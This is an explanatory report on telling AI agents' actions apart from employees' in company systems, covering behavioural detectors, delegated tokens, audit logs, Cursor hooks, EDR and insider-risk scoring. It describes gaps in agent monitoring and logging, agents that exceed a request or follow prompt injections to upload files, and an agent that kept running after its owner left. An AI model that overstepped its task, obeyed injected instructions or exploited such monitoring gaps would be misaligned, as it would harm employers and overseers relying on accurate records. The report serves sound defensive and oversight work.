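| Atlas | Pasting | None | None |

The students' timing also varied much more than any agent's, and the students often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V, the Windows shortcut.

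The students' pointers moved across the page before each click, leaving a continuous trail of events, while the agents' pointers appeared at the target and clicked. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Some went straight to the element they needed, probably because they could read the page's underlying code, and others moved down the page in short bursts. Scroll length alone would be a poor test, because ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer on average than the students did.

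The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.9994 with the behavioural features alone and 0.82 with the browser features alone. It made no errors with both sets. Using browser features alone, it could not separate Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome on the same Mac because their browser fingerprints were identical.

That failure matters for a company, where an agent extension and the employee share one browser. Wang and colleagues found no browser fingerprint shared by a student and an agent, partly because, they note, the students used their own computers and the agents ran on the laboratory's or the provider's. If an employee and Claude for Chrome took turns on one laptop, most or all of those 418 features could be the same for both.

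### Why a perfect score was fairly easy to get

All 1,000 agent visits followed the same three prompts, down to the flight number and seat, so the agent sessions in the test set must have looked very much like those in the training set. The same may be true of the students' sessions, because the paper does not mention keeping each student's sessions in the same set. If the data were split at random, nearly all the students in the test set also had sessions in the training set.

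In a harder test, the classifier was trained on two tasks and tested on the third. With behavioural features alone, F1 fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for the shop and 0.63 for the flight booking. These scores also count cases where one agent was mistaken for another, so the classifier may have separated agents from people better than they suggest. With the browser features added, F1 was between 0.93 and 0.97. However, those features held up because each agent ran in the same few environments for every task. They would not help identify an agent running in an employee's own browser.

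The comparison with Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues turned on two controls from Cloudflare's free plan that block AI bots, then sent all seven agents to the site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. The other six finished their tasks, although Cloudflare blocked some requests from Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI servers. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because Manus identifies itself.

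"Seven out of seven against one out of seven" therefore compares a classifier trained on these exact agents with a free tool that mostly looks for bots that identify themselves. The researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid products or measure how often either system would stop a person on an ordinary website. The result shows that a company can't rely on agents to identify themselves, but it gives little indication of how FP-Agent would compare with a commercial detector that also analyses behaviour.

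### Three related studies with different targets

In a June 2026 study, Fayolle and colleagues tried to identify the type of tool behind a visit without measuring typing or pointer movement. They had six AI agents and six conventional automation tools visit test websites, then examined the network address, the browser fingerprint and the opening message of the encrypted connection. That message lists the encryption methods a program supports, in a pattern that depends on the software. Claude for Chrome produced the same three patterns as a person using the same version of Chrome.

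The classifier was 60% accurate using the network address alone, 45% using the encryption pattern alone and 81% using both. It was 93% accurate using browser properties alone and 99.3% using everything combined. The data included only 40 human visits, so a typical test set would have contained about eight. All 40 came from two Linux laptops, which also ran the local agents. With so few machines, the classifier may have distinguished Claude for Chrome from a person by an incidental setting rather than something the extension always changes.

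Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, added behaviour to the network and browser evidence. They compared six agents with people and conventional crawlers on a site with awkward features, such as a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. Their decision tree eventually made no errors in this set-up, but after three requests from a visitor its F1 score was only a little over 0.60. Claude's and Gemini's agents sent almost identical network traffic, and the researchers told them apart by their mouse movement and key presses. So the absence of a pointer path in FP-Agent may be specific to the seven products that Wang and colleagues chose, and a company shouldn't assume it holds for all agents.

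In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) try to identify which language model controls a session already recognised as an agent's. They present this as a danger because a hostile website that identified the model could choose attacks known to work against it. They collected no human sessions. Fourteen models answered questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon through the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its actions.

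Averaged over all 14 models, F1 for identifying which model was acting was between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The abstract's figure of "up to 96% F1" is for the best single model on one group of tasks. The pauses between actions were the most useful evidence. They seem to reflect the model's own pace, and the classifier still worked fairly well when Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three of the models on different serving software.

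The model's name matters little for attribution in a company because it doesn't identify the employee or the task. But this study tested changes in conditions more thoroughly than the others did, and its results give reason for caution about all the studies.

| Test | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the classifier identifies | A human or one of seven agents | A human or the type of automation tool | One of 14 models behind a known agent |
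| Human data | 56 students | 40 visits from two laptops | None |
| An agent or model absent from training | Not tested | Not tested | Weak detection |
| A task absent from training | F1 as low as 0.63 from behaviour | Not tested | F1 of 0.41 to 0.56 on the same website |
| Software changes | Observed, no separate test | Observed, no separate test | Near chance with a different harness |
| Assistive technology and password managers | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
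| A person and an agent alternating | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

### What would change in a company

The small number of participants limits how precisely these studies can estimate false-alert rates. A fifth of the student sessions in FP-Agent is about 109 sessions. Even if the classifier labelled all of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate would extend to about 3.3%, and that assumes the sessions came from 109 unrelated people.

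Suppose a company has 10,000 browser sessions a day and agents conduct 500 of them. A detector that finds every agent but wrongly flags 3.3% of human sessions would produce about 314 false alerts a day, for a precision of 61%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision would be 98%. False alerts are a much smaller problem here than in the search for theft, because agent sessions are far more common than thefts. But FP-Agent does not show which of the two rates a company would get. The precision it reports would not carry over either, because agents made up 93% of the sessions in its data.

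Agents that a classifier wasn't trained on are a further problem. FP-Agent has no "unknown" label, and Wang and colleagues say it isn't designed to identify agents it hasn't seen. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of training and measured how well the classifier recognised it as unfamiliar, using AUROC, a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most models scored above 0.60, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one group of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite scored as low as 0.38, even though it was one of the easiest models to identify when the classifier had trained on it.

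A software update could change a known agent enough that a classifier no longer recognizes it. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed while Wang and colleagues were collecting data, and Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change within four months. Neither group trained a classifier on an old version and tested it on a newer one. The closest evidence comes from Lugoloobi and colleagues, who changed the harness instead. With six models, they obtained F1 scores of about 0.80 to 0.83 when training and testing used the same harness, and 0.10 to 0.21 when the harnesses differed, compared with about 0.17 for guessing.

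Even new instructions can greatly lower a classifier's score. When Lugoloobi and colleagues gave four models a standard procedure for shopping, the score of a classifier trained on the original prompts fell from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining it on sessions with the new prompt raised the score to 0.96. Retraining took seconds, but it requires labelled sessions, which took about three days and $2,890 in commercial model fees to produce for the main study. A company would have to repeat at least part of that work whenever an important agent changed. Wang and colleagues also expect detection to become harder if developers make their agents' input more like a person's.

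A company has an advantage over an ordinary website because it can collect training examples from the applications its employees use every day. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a classifier trained on Wikipedia was nearly useless on Amazon, and vice versa. But when they trained on both groups of tasks from one site, F1 on that site was between 0.71 and 0.81. A classifier for a single application, such as the customer database, is therefore more plausible than one for the whole web.

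The company would also need permission to record the events. It can add a script to its own database but not to an outside storage service, so wider coverage would require a company-controlled browser or extension. This would collect sensitive information about everyone, and telemetry detailed enough to distinguish agents from people may also distinguish employees from one another. Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and colleagues on 150,000 people, which found that users lose 78% to 85% of their anonymity in the first minute of a new browsing session.

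### People who don't type like the students

The most important feature in FP-Agent's combined classifier was whether the visitor had pasted anything. That makes sense for a group of agents that includes Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent, but office workers also paste often. An employee who copies an order number from an email into a form also produces a paste event and no typing rhythm. The students in the study had little reason to paste, since the flight and shopping tasks needed only short entries and the forum task called for a summary in the visitor's own words.

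Password managers are an even harder case because they typically fill in a name and password without pressing any keys, much as Claude for Chrome does by default. On a login page, a person using one can therefore look almost the same as an agent. The rest of the session might correct the mistake, but a short visit may contain little besides the login.

Assistive technology raises the same difficulty with more serious consequences. Dictation software can enter a whole phrase at once, and someone who uses a screen reader may move around a page entirely by keyboard. A classifier trained on 56 undergraduates could mistake either person for a machine, and a company that acted on the result might repeatedly challenge or lock out its disabled employees. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants represent a narrow group. They report no test with assistive technology or password managers,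 so the size of the error is unknown. Any company considering this kind of detector should run that test before letting it interrupt anyone.

### When the employee and the agent share a session

The studies give each session a single label, but a real session can mix human and agent actions. For example, an employee might log in, ask the agent to fill in a form, correct two fields by hand and then let the agent continue, so that both work on the same page under the same account.

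Averages over such a session may describe neither the employee nor the agent. If the employee types 50 characters with gaps of 120 milliseconds and the agent types 200 with gaps of 5 milliseconds, the average gap is 28 milliseconds. None of the students or agents in FP-Agent had an average near that. The classifier would still assign the session one of its labels, and any of them would be wrong for part of the session.

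One remedy is to divide the session into short periods and label each one, but short periods contain less evidence. Wang and colleagues gave their classifier progressively longer opening segments of each session. Its accuracy levelled off after about a minute with both kinds of fingerprint, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. Naming the model is harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues needed about 100 events to get close to their full score, and after ten events F1 was only 0.27.

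Starting a download may take one click. When the agents in FP-Agent clicked, the pointer had no path leading up to the target, which was distinctive. Monitoring software might be able to check each click for this sign, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how reliable that would be. A tap on a touchscreen or a press of the Enter key has no pointer path either. For now, the evidence supports "an agent probably conducted this session" much better than "the agent, and not the employee, started this download".

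### A click does not reveal who wanted it

Suppose a future detector attributed every click correctly and showed that an agent had clicked "download" for each of the 400 customer files. The investigator could rule out copying by hand, but the agent could produce the same clicks at the same speed whether it was doing what the employee asked, exceeding the request or following a prompt injection.

Evidence of human input can also mislead. An agent might select the files and fill in the destination, then leave the final click to the employee. The pointer path would be human, so the upload would count as the employee's action even if they had never looked at the list of files. Keystroke timings and pointer paths don't show what the employee wanted. To find that out, an investigator would need the employee's request to the agent and a record of what the agent read before it acted.

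## Separate identities and audit logs for agents acting on a person's behalf

A company can give each agent its own identity and require the agent to present it when requesting access. Its logs can then record the agent alongside the employee, so the company doesn't have to infer who acted from typing rhythms or process trees. How much an investigator learns from a log entry depends on how the agent obtained access and which details the company's systems keep.

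Programs usually gain access with a token, which is signed data that a login service issues and the program presents in place of a password. Its fields include the user, the service that should accept it and its expiry time.

### One request and three possible log entries

Suppose the sales employee tells an agent to "summarise this contract folder", and the agent reads 30 contracts from the company's file store.

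In the simplest design, the agent uses the employee's own token, so the file store records the agent's 30 contract reads as the employee's. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) calls this impersonation because the file store can't distinguish the agent from the employee.

A company could instead give the agent a shared service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. The file store then records 30 reads by "contract-agent". If only agents use that account, the investigator knows that an agent opened the contracts. But if 50 employees send requests through it, the entries don't show which of them asked for the summary. The account also needs access to every folder that any of the 50 might ask about, so unless the agent checks each employee's permissions, an employee could get a summary of contracts they aren't allowed to open.

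With a delegated token, the agent presents both names. In the format that Jones and colleagues define, the main fields would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "sales-employee@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "contract-agent" },
  "aud": "https://files.company.example",
  "scope": "read"
}
```

The "sub" field (for subject) identifies the employee whose rights the agent is using, and "act" (for actor) identifies the agent. The other two fields restrict the token to the file store and to read-only access.

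| Design | Name in the log | Person or agent? | Which employee? | For what purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's token alone | Employee | Unknown | Known | Unknown |
| Shared service account | Agent's account | Agent, if only agents use the account | Unknown | Unknown |
| Delegated token | Employee and agent | Agent | Known | Unknown |

To get a delegated token, the agent sends the login service the employee's token and its own. The service checks both, applies the company's rules and issues a new token that names both the employee and the agent. The employee's token can include a "may_act" field that identifies who may act for the employee. Jones and colleagues note that if the agent sends only the employee's token, delegation is impossible and the result is impersonation again.

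The file store also has to copy the "act" field into its log. If it records only the subject, the log entry will be the same as in the first design.

When one agent passes part of a task to another, the token can list the earlier actors inside the "act" field. This helps an investigator follow the chain, but the file store may consider only the employee and the current agent when deciding whether to allow access.

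Delegated tokens don't necessarily stop an agent from running after its owner leaves, as Juncker's research agent did. Exchanging the employee's token for the agent's doesn't tightly link the two, so cancelling the employee's token doesn't automatically cancel the agent's. Giving the agent's token a short lifetime helps, and one example token in the specification expires after 60 seconds.

### What the standards settle

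*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) is an approved standard published in January 2020 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It wasn't written for AI agents, and an "act" field alone doesn't prove that one was involved. In the specification's example, the actor is an administrator working on behalf of a user.

Two IETF drafts address what the standard leaves open. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to show delegation across several kinds of token and to state what type of entity the actor is. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check a chain of actors as a task passes between services.

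Both are individual proposals, not standards. They expire on 1 November and 17 December 2026 respectively unless renewed. Auth0, a login service, has nevertheless adopted McGuinness's draft and added fields that identify the type of entity in each position. A company that relies on those fields may have to change its log searches if the draft changes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, which sets no requirements, and asked for comments.

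### Microsoft's Entra Agent ID

Entra is Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and logins, and Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents. Microsoft describes an agent identity as a special software account with no credentials of its own. The credentials belong to a "blueprint", a template from which a company can create many agents.

Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how such an agent gets access on a person's behalf. The sales employee logs in to an application, which passes the employee's token to the blueprint. The blueprint proves its identity and obtains a second token for that agent. The agent presents both tokens to Entra, which checks that they belong together and then issues a third token that the file store will accept. The principle is the same as in RFC 8693, but Microsoft uses a different type of request and puts the names in different fields.

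Microsoft distinguishes three ways for an agent to act, and only the first leaves the employee's name in the token:

| How the agent acts | Subject ("oid" field) | Actor ("azp" or "appid" field) | Sign that an agent is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a logged-in person | The employee | The agent | Actor code 11 |
| With its own permissions | The agent | The agent | Actor and subject code 11 |
| Through its own user account | The agent's user account | The agent | Actor code 11, subject code 13 |

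In the third case, Entra gives the subject's type as "user", so a log that kept only that field would make the agent look like a person. If the sales employee emails such an agent to ask for the summary, the token doesn't show who sent the request. But Microsoft says somebody must explicitly share files with this kind of agent before it can read them, so a record of who shared the contract folder could help identify the employee.

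Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that stealing the blueprint's credentials may affect every agent created from it. The attacker's actions could then appear in the log under an agent that had done nothing.

Entra's own logs cover logins and changes to accounts, but Microsoft's descriptions differ on whether they identify agents. In June 2026, Microsoft said the audit logs didn't distinguish agents from other identities by default. An agent appeared as an ordinary software account, or as a user if it had a user account, and an investigator had to look up its ID to tell that it was an agent. By September, the documentation for Microsoft's Chinese cloud service described an "agentType" field, in which any value other than "notAgentic" means an agent was involved.

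The June description may be out of date, or the feature may not have reached every customer. A company can check by creating a test agent and looking for its entries. It should also check its alerts, because Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing monitoring rules don't recognise the new values. Scripts that fetch the logs also need to add a special request header to receive two of these values, one of which marks an agent's user account.

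### What Microsoft 365 records when an agent reads a file

The file reads themselves appear in the audit log of Microsoft 365, the company's office software. When an employee uses Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, or an agent built with Microsoft's tools, the software automatically creates a record of the interaction. According to Microsoft, the record can include:

- the user, the time and the application in which the interaction took place;
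- the agent's name, identifier and version;
- each file that the agent accessed, with its location and confidentiality label;
- whether the agent read, created or modified the file, and whether it succeeded;
- whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in the file.

An investigator could learn much more about the contract folder from this than from the first design. They could see that the employee used a named agent and compare the contracts it read with those in the folder. The prompt-injection field might also point to a malicious document, but Microsoft gives no error rate for the detector, so a negative result doesn't prove that a document is safe.

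The record identifies the employee's request by a message number but leaves out the wording. Microsoft stores requests and replies in the user's mailbox, where an authorised investigator can search for them. The company can therefore still see that the employee typed "summarise this contract folder", at least for the applications this system covers.

An audit log entry is stronger evidence that an agent acted than a missing entry is that it did not. In August 2025 a security researcher disclosed that Copilot could summarise a file without recording the access in the audit log, and Microsoft corrected the fault. Microsoft offers administrators a report on which agents access company files, but *Monitor agent access to SharePoint and OneDrive* says the audit data behind it may not include every event. The report covers registered agents and goes back at most 28 days.

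Coverage also varies by product. Microsoft keeps records of other companies' AI applications only if the customer turns the feature on, charges separately for them, and retains them for 180 days. Even some administrators' actions leave no record. In *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, Asböck (2026) blocked several kinds of agent and found log entries for some of the blocks, but none for blocks of Microsoft's prebuilt agents or SharePoint agents.

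Security teams can also lose track of confidential data after an agent reads it. In Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, a file created by an agent doesn't inherit the confidentiality labels of its source files. A summary of 30 confidential contracts would therefore start without a label. If the employee later sent it outside the company, a DLP rule that looked only for the label would miss it.

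### Recording an agent's steps from inside: Elastic and Cursor

Microsoft's records mainly cover work in its own services. A coding agent on a laptop can read local files and run commands without using those services. *13 million tool calls* describes how Elastic, which sells search and security software, recorded such activity by its own developers in Cursor.

Elastic used Cursor's hooks, which are points in an agent's loop where outside code can record, change or stop a step. Before the agent runs a command or reads a file, for instance, Cursor sends a description of the step to a program chosen by the company. Elastic's program, a script of about 280 lines, immediately approves the step, then logs the employee, machine, session, tool, and any command or file path. Because the approval comes first, a logging fault is unlikely to interrupt anyone's work.

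In the first two months after a rollout in May, the script recorded more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. That is roughly 200 events per machine per day. The number of separate actions must be lower, because Cursor can report one command both before and after it runs.

Elastic's log showed about four file reads for every shell command, which surprised the company's security team. It also showed more than 300 outside tool servers that agents could use, 86% of which had only one or two users. Previously, the company knew only about the servers that employees remembered to mention.

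Suppose the sales employee runs the contract task in Cursor. An investigator could group the log entries by session and see which files the agent read before each command. Since these hooks run when the agent takes a step, an entry is good evidence that the agent, not the employee, opened a file. If the agent uploaded the contracts to an unfamiliar address, the investigator could search the files it had just read for injected instructions.

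Elastic doesn't log prompts, model responses or file contents, which it says made the rollout easier to discuss with its engineers. It restricts access to the remaining data because the log shows in detail how individuals work. Each entry still includes the original description that Cursor sends, so a company copying the script should check that this description contains only data it intends to collect. Leaving out the prompts protects employees' privacy but also removes the clearest evidence of what they asked the agent to do.

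The log may have gaps that a management console doesn't show. Elastic's console showed a successful installation while no records arrived, because Cursor reads the hook settings only when it starts. In another case, a space in the script's file path stopped the script from running, and no error message appeared. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and on a Mac the log file's owner can edit it until Elastic's software has sent it on. Elastic recommends looking for machines that have Cursor installed but send no hook records.

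### EDR as an independent witness

Hook records also depend on the agent's software. Elastic wrote the script, but Cursor controls when it runs and what information it receives. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) raises this objection to agent vendors' logs in general, because the evidence about a misbehaving agent comes from the software under investigation. The consultancy recommends EDR because EDR records don't depend on what the agent reports.

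Its example is Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, which runs in a small virtual machine but can work with files and applications on the main system. Security Risk Advisors searches the records of Microsoft Defender and gives each action a score:

| Score | Category | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | Direct action on the computer | Claude's own program, or another obvious agent process, performed the action |
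| 80–100 | Direct network activity | An AI process connected to its vendor or to Microsoft 365 |
| 50–79 | Action through another program | Word, for example, changed a file that Claude had recently touched in the same session |
| 30–49 | Weak evidence | Some signs, but too few for an attribution |
| Below 30 | Background activity | Updates and similar processes |

The third category is the difficult one. If Claude opens Word and edits a contract, Word is the program that changes the file, so the method attributes the edit to Claude if Claude recently read the file and was active shortly before. But an employee who asks Claude for a summary may well open the same contract a minute later to check it. If the employee then corrects a date by hand, the method will attribute that edit to Claude too.

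Security Risk Advisors presents the scores as a starting point and doesn't report testing them on actions whose origin was known, so a score of 90 doesn't mean the attribution is right 90% of the time. To find the error rate, a company would need to run a trial in which people and Claude work on the same files while a separate recording shows who did what.

Elastic is less optimistic about EDR, saying that a coding agent's actions are indistinguishable from the developer's because they happen under the developer's account in processes the developer launched. That seems too sweeping, because Sophos linked blocked commands to agents through their process trees. It is more plausible where the employee and the agent use the same application for the same kind of work. Neither Elastic, which promotes its log system, nor Security Risk Advisors, which sells help with EDR, is neutral.

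The two kinds of record are more useful together. If the hook log contains a command at 14:20 and EDR shows Cursor starting the same command then, the log entry is much less likely to be false. If EDR shows Cursor running commands for an hour without any hook records, the company knows that part of the log is missing. EDR can't check the log of an agent that reads the contracts entirely in the cloud, so the company would have to check that log against the file store's records instead.

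### Can an observer tell whether someone instructed the agent?

Even a perfect record of an agent's actions doesn't show how far a person directed them. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that outside observers generally can't determine this for an individual action. They studied Moltbook, a social network where every poster is an AI agent and the owners' instructions are private. The question there is whether an agent wrote a post on its own initiative or because its owner told it to.

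For each post $p$, Zerhoudi and colleagues define $z_p = 0$ if the agent acted autonomously and $z_p = 1$ if a person directed it. The observer has only the post's text, timing, community, votes and replies. For any autonomous post, the owner could instead have privately instructed the agent to produce the same post at the same time. The observer would see the same data in both cases, so Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that $z_p$ is "not identifiable".

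They call this a conjecture, and the reasoning supports a narrower claim than their abstract makes. An instruction that *could* have produced a post rules out certainty, but one explanation may still be much more probable than the other. For an observation $x$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a person directed the post:

$$\frac{P(z_p=1 \mid x)}{P(z_p=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid z_p=1)}{P(x \mid z_p=0)} \times \frac{P(z_p=1)}{P(z_p=0)}$$

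Suppose half of all posts are autonomous, and a certain kind of rambling reply makes up 10% of autonomous posts but only 0.1% of directed ones. Such a reply is 100 times as likely to be autonomous as directed, even though an owner could have dictated it. An outsider can't measure those percentages without a set of posts whose origin is known.

Zerhoudi and colleagues had no such set. They collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents over 12 days, but the data can't be used to test the conjecture because they don't include the private instructions. The data still provide partial evidence. If an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, the post is probably autonomous, but a slower response could be either autonomous or directed by a person. The paper's "one-shot" measure accounted for 52% of activity among agents with weaker signs of a verified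 and established account and 18% among the others, but this difference doesn't show who directed any particular post.

An employer may have more evidence than an observer on Moltbook. The argument depends on the instructions being private, and Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that access to them could partly resolve the question. An employer that manages the agent may be able to read the employee's request, the agent's standing instructions, and any corrections the employee made along the way. It may also have records of the files and tools the agent used, which are not among the observations in the conjecture.

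With those records, an investigator could rule out many explanations of what happened. If the employee wrote "summarise this contract folder" and no later message mentioned an upload, the investigator would have good reason to think the employee hadn't asked this agent to upload anything. The agent might have overreached or followed a prompt injection, and comparing the request with each action could help the investigator tell which.

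Some of the original difficulties remain. The instructions may be incomplete, because an employee could have changed the agent's settings elsewhere or given it a file containing further directions. Instructions also range from vague guidance to exact dictation, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge, although they treat direction as a yes-or-no matter for simplicity. An agent asked for a summary, for example, still chooses which contracts to read closely and which tools to use. As with the 400 customer files, the wording of the task may not reveal the employee's purpose.

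### Unregistered agents and borrowed credentials

These records work best for agents that the company has registered or set up to produce logs. An employee can bypass them by giving their own token to a home-made script, or by letting a browser agent use a session they have already logged in to. The file store then records only the employee, as in the first design. The Cloud Security Alliance survey suggests that sharing access in this way is common.

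Some of this borrowing happens because agents can't sign in to some applications themselves. Microsoft says agent identities can't use Entra's login pages or single sign-on, which lets people open many applications with one login. If an application offers no other means of access, an employee who wants an agent to use it has little choice but to lend the agent their own session.

Elastic distributes the hooks to its Linux workstations through the company's Cursor account, so they don't reach a developer who logs in with a personal account. Programs such as Agent Detector may find some unregistered agents, but finding one doesn't add its name to file reads the company has already logged.

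Suppose a file store logs 10,000 reads in a day, 9,000 by people and 1,000 by agents. If 600 of the agents' reads use registered identities, the log's agent field has a recall of 60%. Its precision could be close to 100%, because an employee's read wouldn't normally carry an agent's name. But agents made 400, or about 4%, of the 9,400 reads logged under only a person's name. The share could be much higher among bulk downloads, which are quicker to delegate than to do by hand and are the entries most likely to interest an investigator.

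An employee who builds an agent may also have access to its credentials and could use them to read the contracts personally. The log would name the agent, and the employee could blame it. Requiring every program that requests a token to register would not prevent this. It also would not stop a script that copied a valid token from an approved application, because the file store would record the approved application's name.

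## Judging employees' intent from their behaviour

Identity records and agent logs can show that an agent copied the 400 customer files for the sales employee, but not why the employee wanted them. Insider-risk tools try to infer the reason from how far the employee's activity departs from the behavioural baseline and how closely it resembles past cases of theft.

### From events to a risk score

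Suppose the sales employee's baseline for the past three months is an average of 15 customer files a day, with a standard deviation of 5 (a measure of how much the number varies from day to day). The simplest score is the distance from the average, counted in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{400 - 15}{5} = 77$$

A tool can use the same calculation to compare an employee with colleagues in the same job. Other detectors use a neural network to learn which actions usually follow others. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) trains its model only on normal activity, so anything that departs from the patterns it learned looks suspicious.

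One unusual day is weak evidence, so tools also join events into sequences. In this example the points are invented, but the events are typical of what such tools look for:

| Event | Points | If the employee is stealing | If the employee is handing over accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR records a resignation | 20 | They are joining a competitor | They are leaving for any reason |
| The employee downloads 400 customer files | 30 | They want the customer list | Their successor needs the files |
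| The employee renames the archive from "customers" to "MB-final" | 15 | They are hiding the contents | They are following the successor's naming system |
| The employee uploads the archive to an outside storage service | 25 | The account is their own | Their manager chose the account |

An employee who takes this sequence of actions scores 90, whether they are stealing files or preparing a handover. If four departing employees a year do it to steal files and 40 do it to prepare a handover, the tool gives all 44 the same score, and only 9% of them are thieves. Raising the threshold above 90 would remove the false alarms but also miss these thefts. To tell the two groups apart, an investigator needs information from outside the sequence, such as the manager's email asking for the handover or the name of the storage account's owner.

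Training on past cases doesn't solve this. A detector trained that way learns which sequences of actions known thieves produced, and a high score means a new sequence resembles those. The detector also depends on the judgement of the people who investigated the cases, because thefts they missed are labelled as normal work in the training data.

*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) comes closer than most to modelling intent directly. It treats each employee as being in one of four hidden states (loyal, negligent, disgruntled or malicious) and updates the probability of each state as new activity arrives. It interprets an upload using earlier file activity, and file activity using the login before it. But someone has to specify how likely each kind of activity is in each state. If loyal employees preparing a handover make the same uploads about as often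 as malicious employees do, an upload hardly changes the odds that an employee is malicious rather than loyal.

### How the CERT datasets were made

Testing a method of judging intent requires records of people whose intentions the researchers know. Companies seldom share such records. The CERT division of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute keeps more than 1,000 case studies of real insiders, but *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) found no comprehensive real-world dataset open to researchers. Most studies use the division's simulated datasets instead.

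In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain how they made the data for a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The data was meant to imitate 500 days of logs from every workstation in a large organisation. Their generator links the simulated employees through departments, projects and friendships, and assigns them computers, files and printers. Each employee has a fixed personality and a level of job satisfaction that changes over time. These hidden values affect the logs, so an employee whose satisfaction falls becomes less punctual. The text of emails and web pages comes from Wikipedia articles, at first as loose words and later as whole sentences.

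Glasser and Lindauer then added a few malicious employees, following scenarios they had developed with counter-intelligence experts. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, list the five in release 6.2:

- An employee starts logging in after hours, uses a removable drive, uploads data to WikiLeaks and leaves.
- An employee browses job sites, approaches competitors and steals data on a thumb drive.
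- A system administrator steals a supervisor's password with a keylogger and sends an alarming mass email.
- An employee logs in to another person's machine, searches for files and emails them home over three months.
- An employee affected by layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

The motives in Glasser and Lindauer's data are certain because somebody wrote them into the scenarios. Glasser and Lindauer describe no innocent counterparts, such as an employee who resigns and uploads files because a manager asked for them, so a detector can do well on this data without having to distinguish theft from a handover.

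The two releases that researchers most need to keep apart differ enormously in how rare the insiders are. The last row of this table applies the same hypothetical detector, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, to both:

| | Release 4.2 | Release 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Malicious insiders | 70 | 5 |
| Share who are malicious | 7% | 0.125% |
| Precision of the same detector | 87% | 10% |

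Jurišić and Tomičić reviewed 131 studies that trained models on CERT data and found that nearly half used release 4.2 and fewer than a quarter used 6.2. They conclude that the field has a "performance bubble", which seems fair given the last row.

Release 6.2 is more realistic in this respect, but it is poor for measuring recall. According to *ADSAGE* (2020), it holds one example of each scenario. Even if a detector found all five insiders, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 48% to 100%. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) reports 29 insiders in the release rather than five, presumably after a mix-up with another release.

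### Scoring events, days or people

A detector can score single events, a day of an employee's activity, or the employee overall, and the choice changes the result. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) evaluated one system both by day and by person, using 252 employees from release 4.2. The system confirms an alert only when several kinds of evidence agree, such as unusual file access and suspicious email.

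| | Scored by employee and day | Scored by person |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of the data | 1.3% (966 of 76,622) | 28% (70 of 252) |
| Precision | About 6% | 57.6% |
| Recall | About 20% | 81.4% |
| F1 | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| False-positive rate | About 4% | About 23% |

Kausar and colleagues published the F1 scores, the person-level precision and recall, and the false positive count of 6.32 a day. The other rates in the table and the number of insiders follow from those figures. The person-level results are consistent with finding 57 of 70 insiders and wrongly flagging 42 of 182 honest employees.

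The system looks much better when results are counted by person rather than by day, because it can miss most of an insider's malicious days and still find the insider. Analysts usually want to identify the person, as Kausar and colleagues argue. But wrongly flagging 23% of honest employees is a very poor result, and easy to overlook because insiders make up so much of the sample. At the same rates, in a company like the one in release 6.2, the system would find four of the five insiders and flag about 920 honest people, for a precision of 0.4%.

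The figures also fit an evaluation on all 70 insiders in the release, so the researchers apparently held none back for a separate test. They wrongly call CERT "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset".

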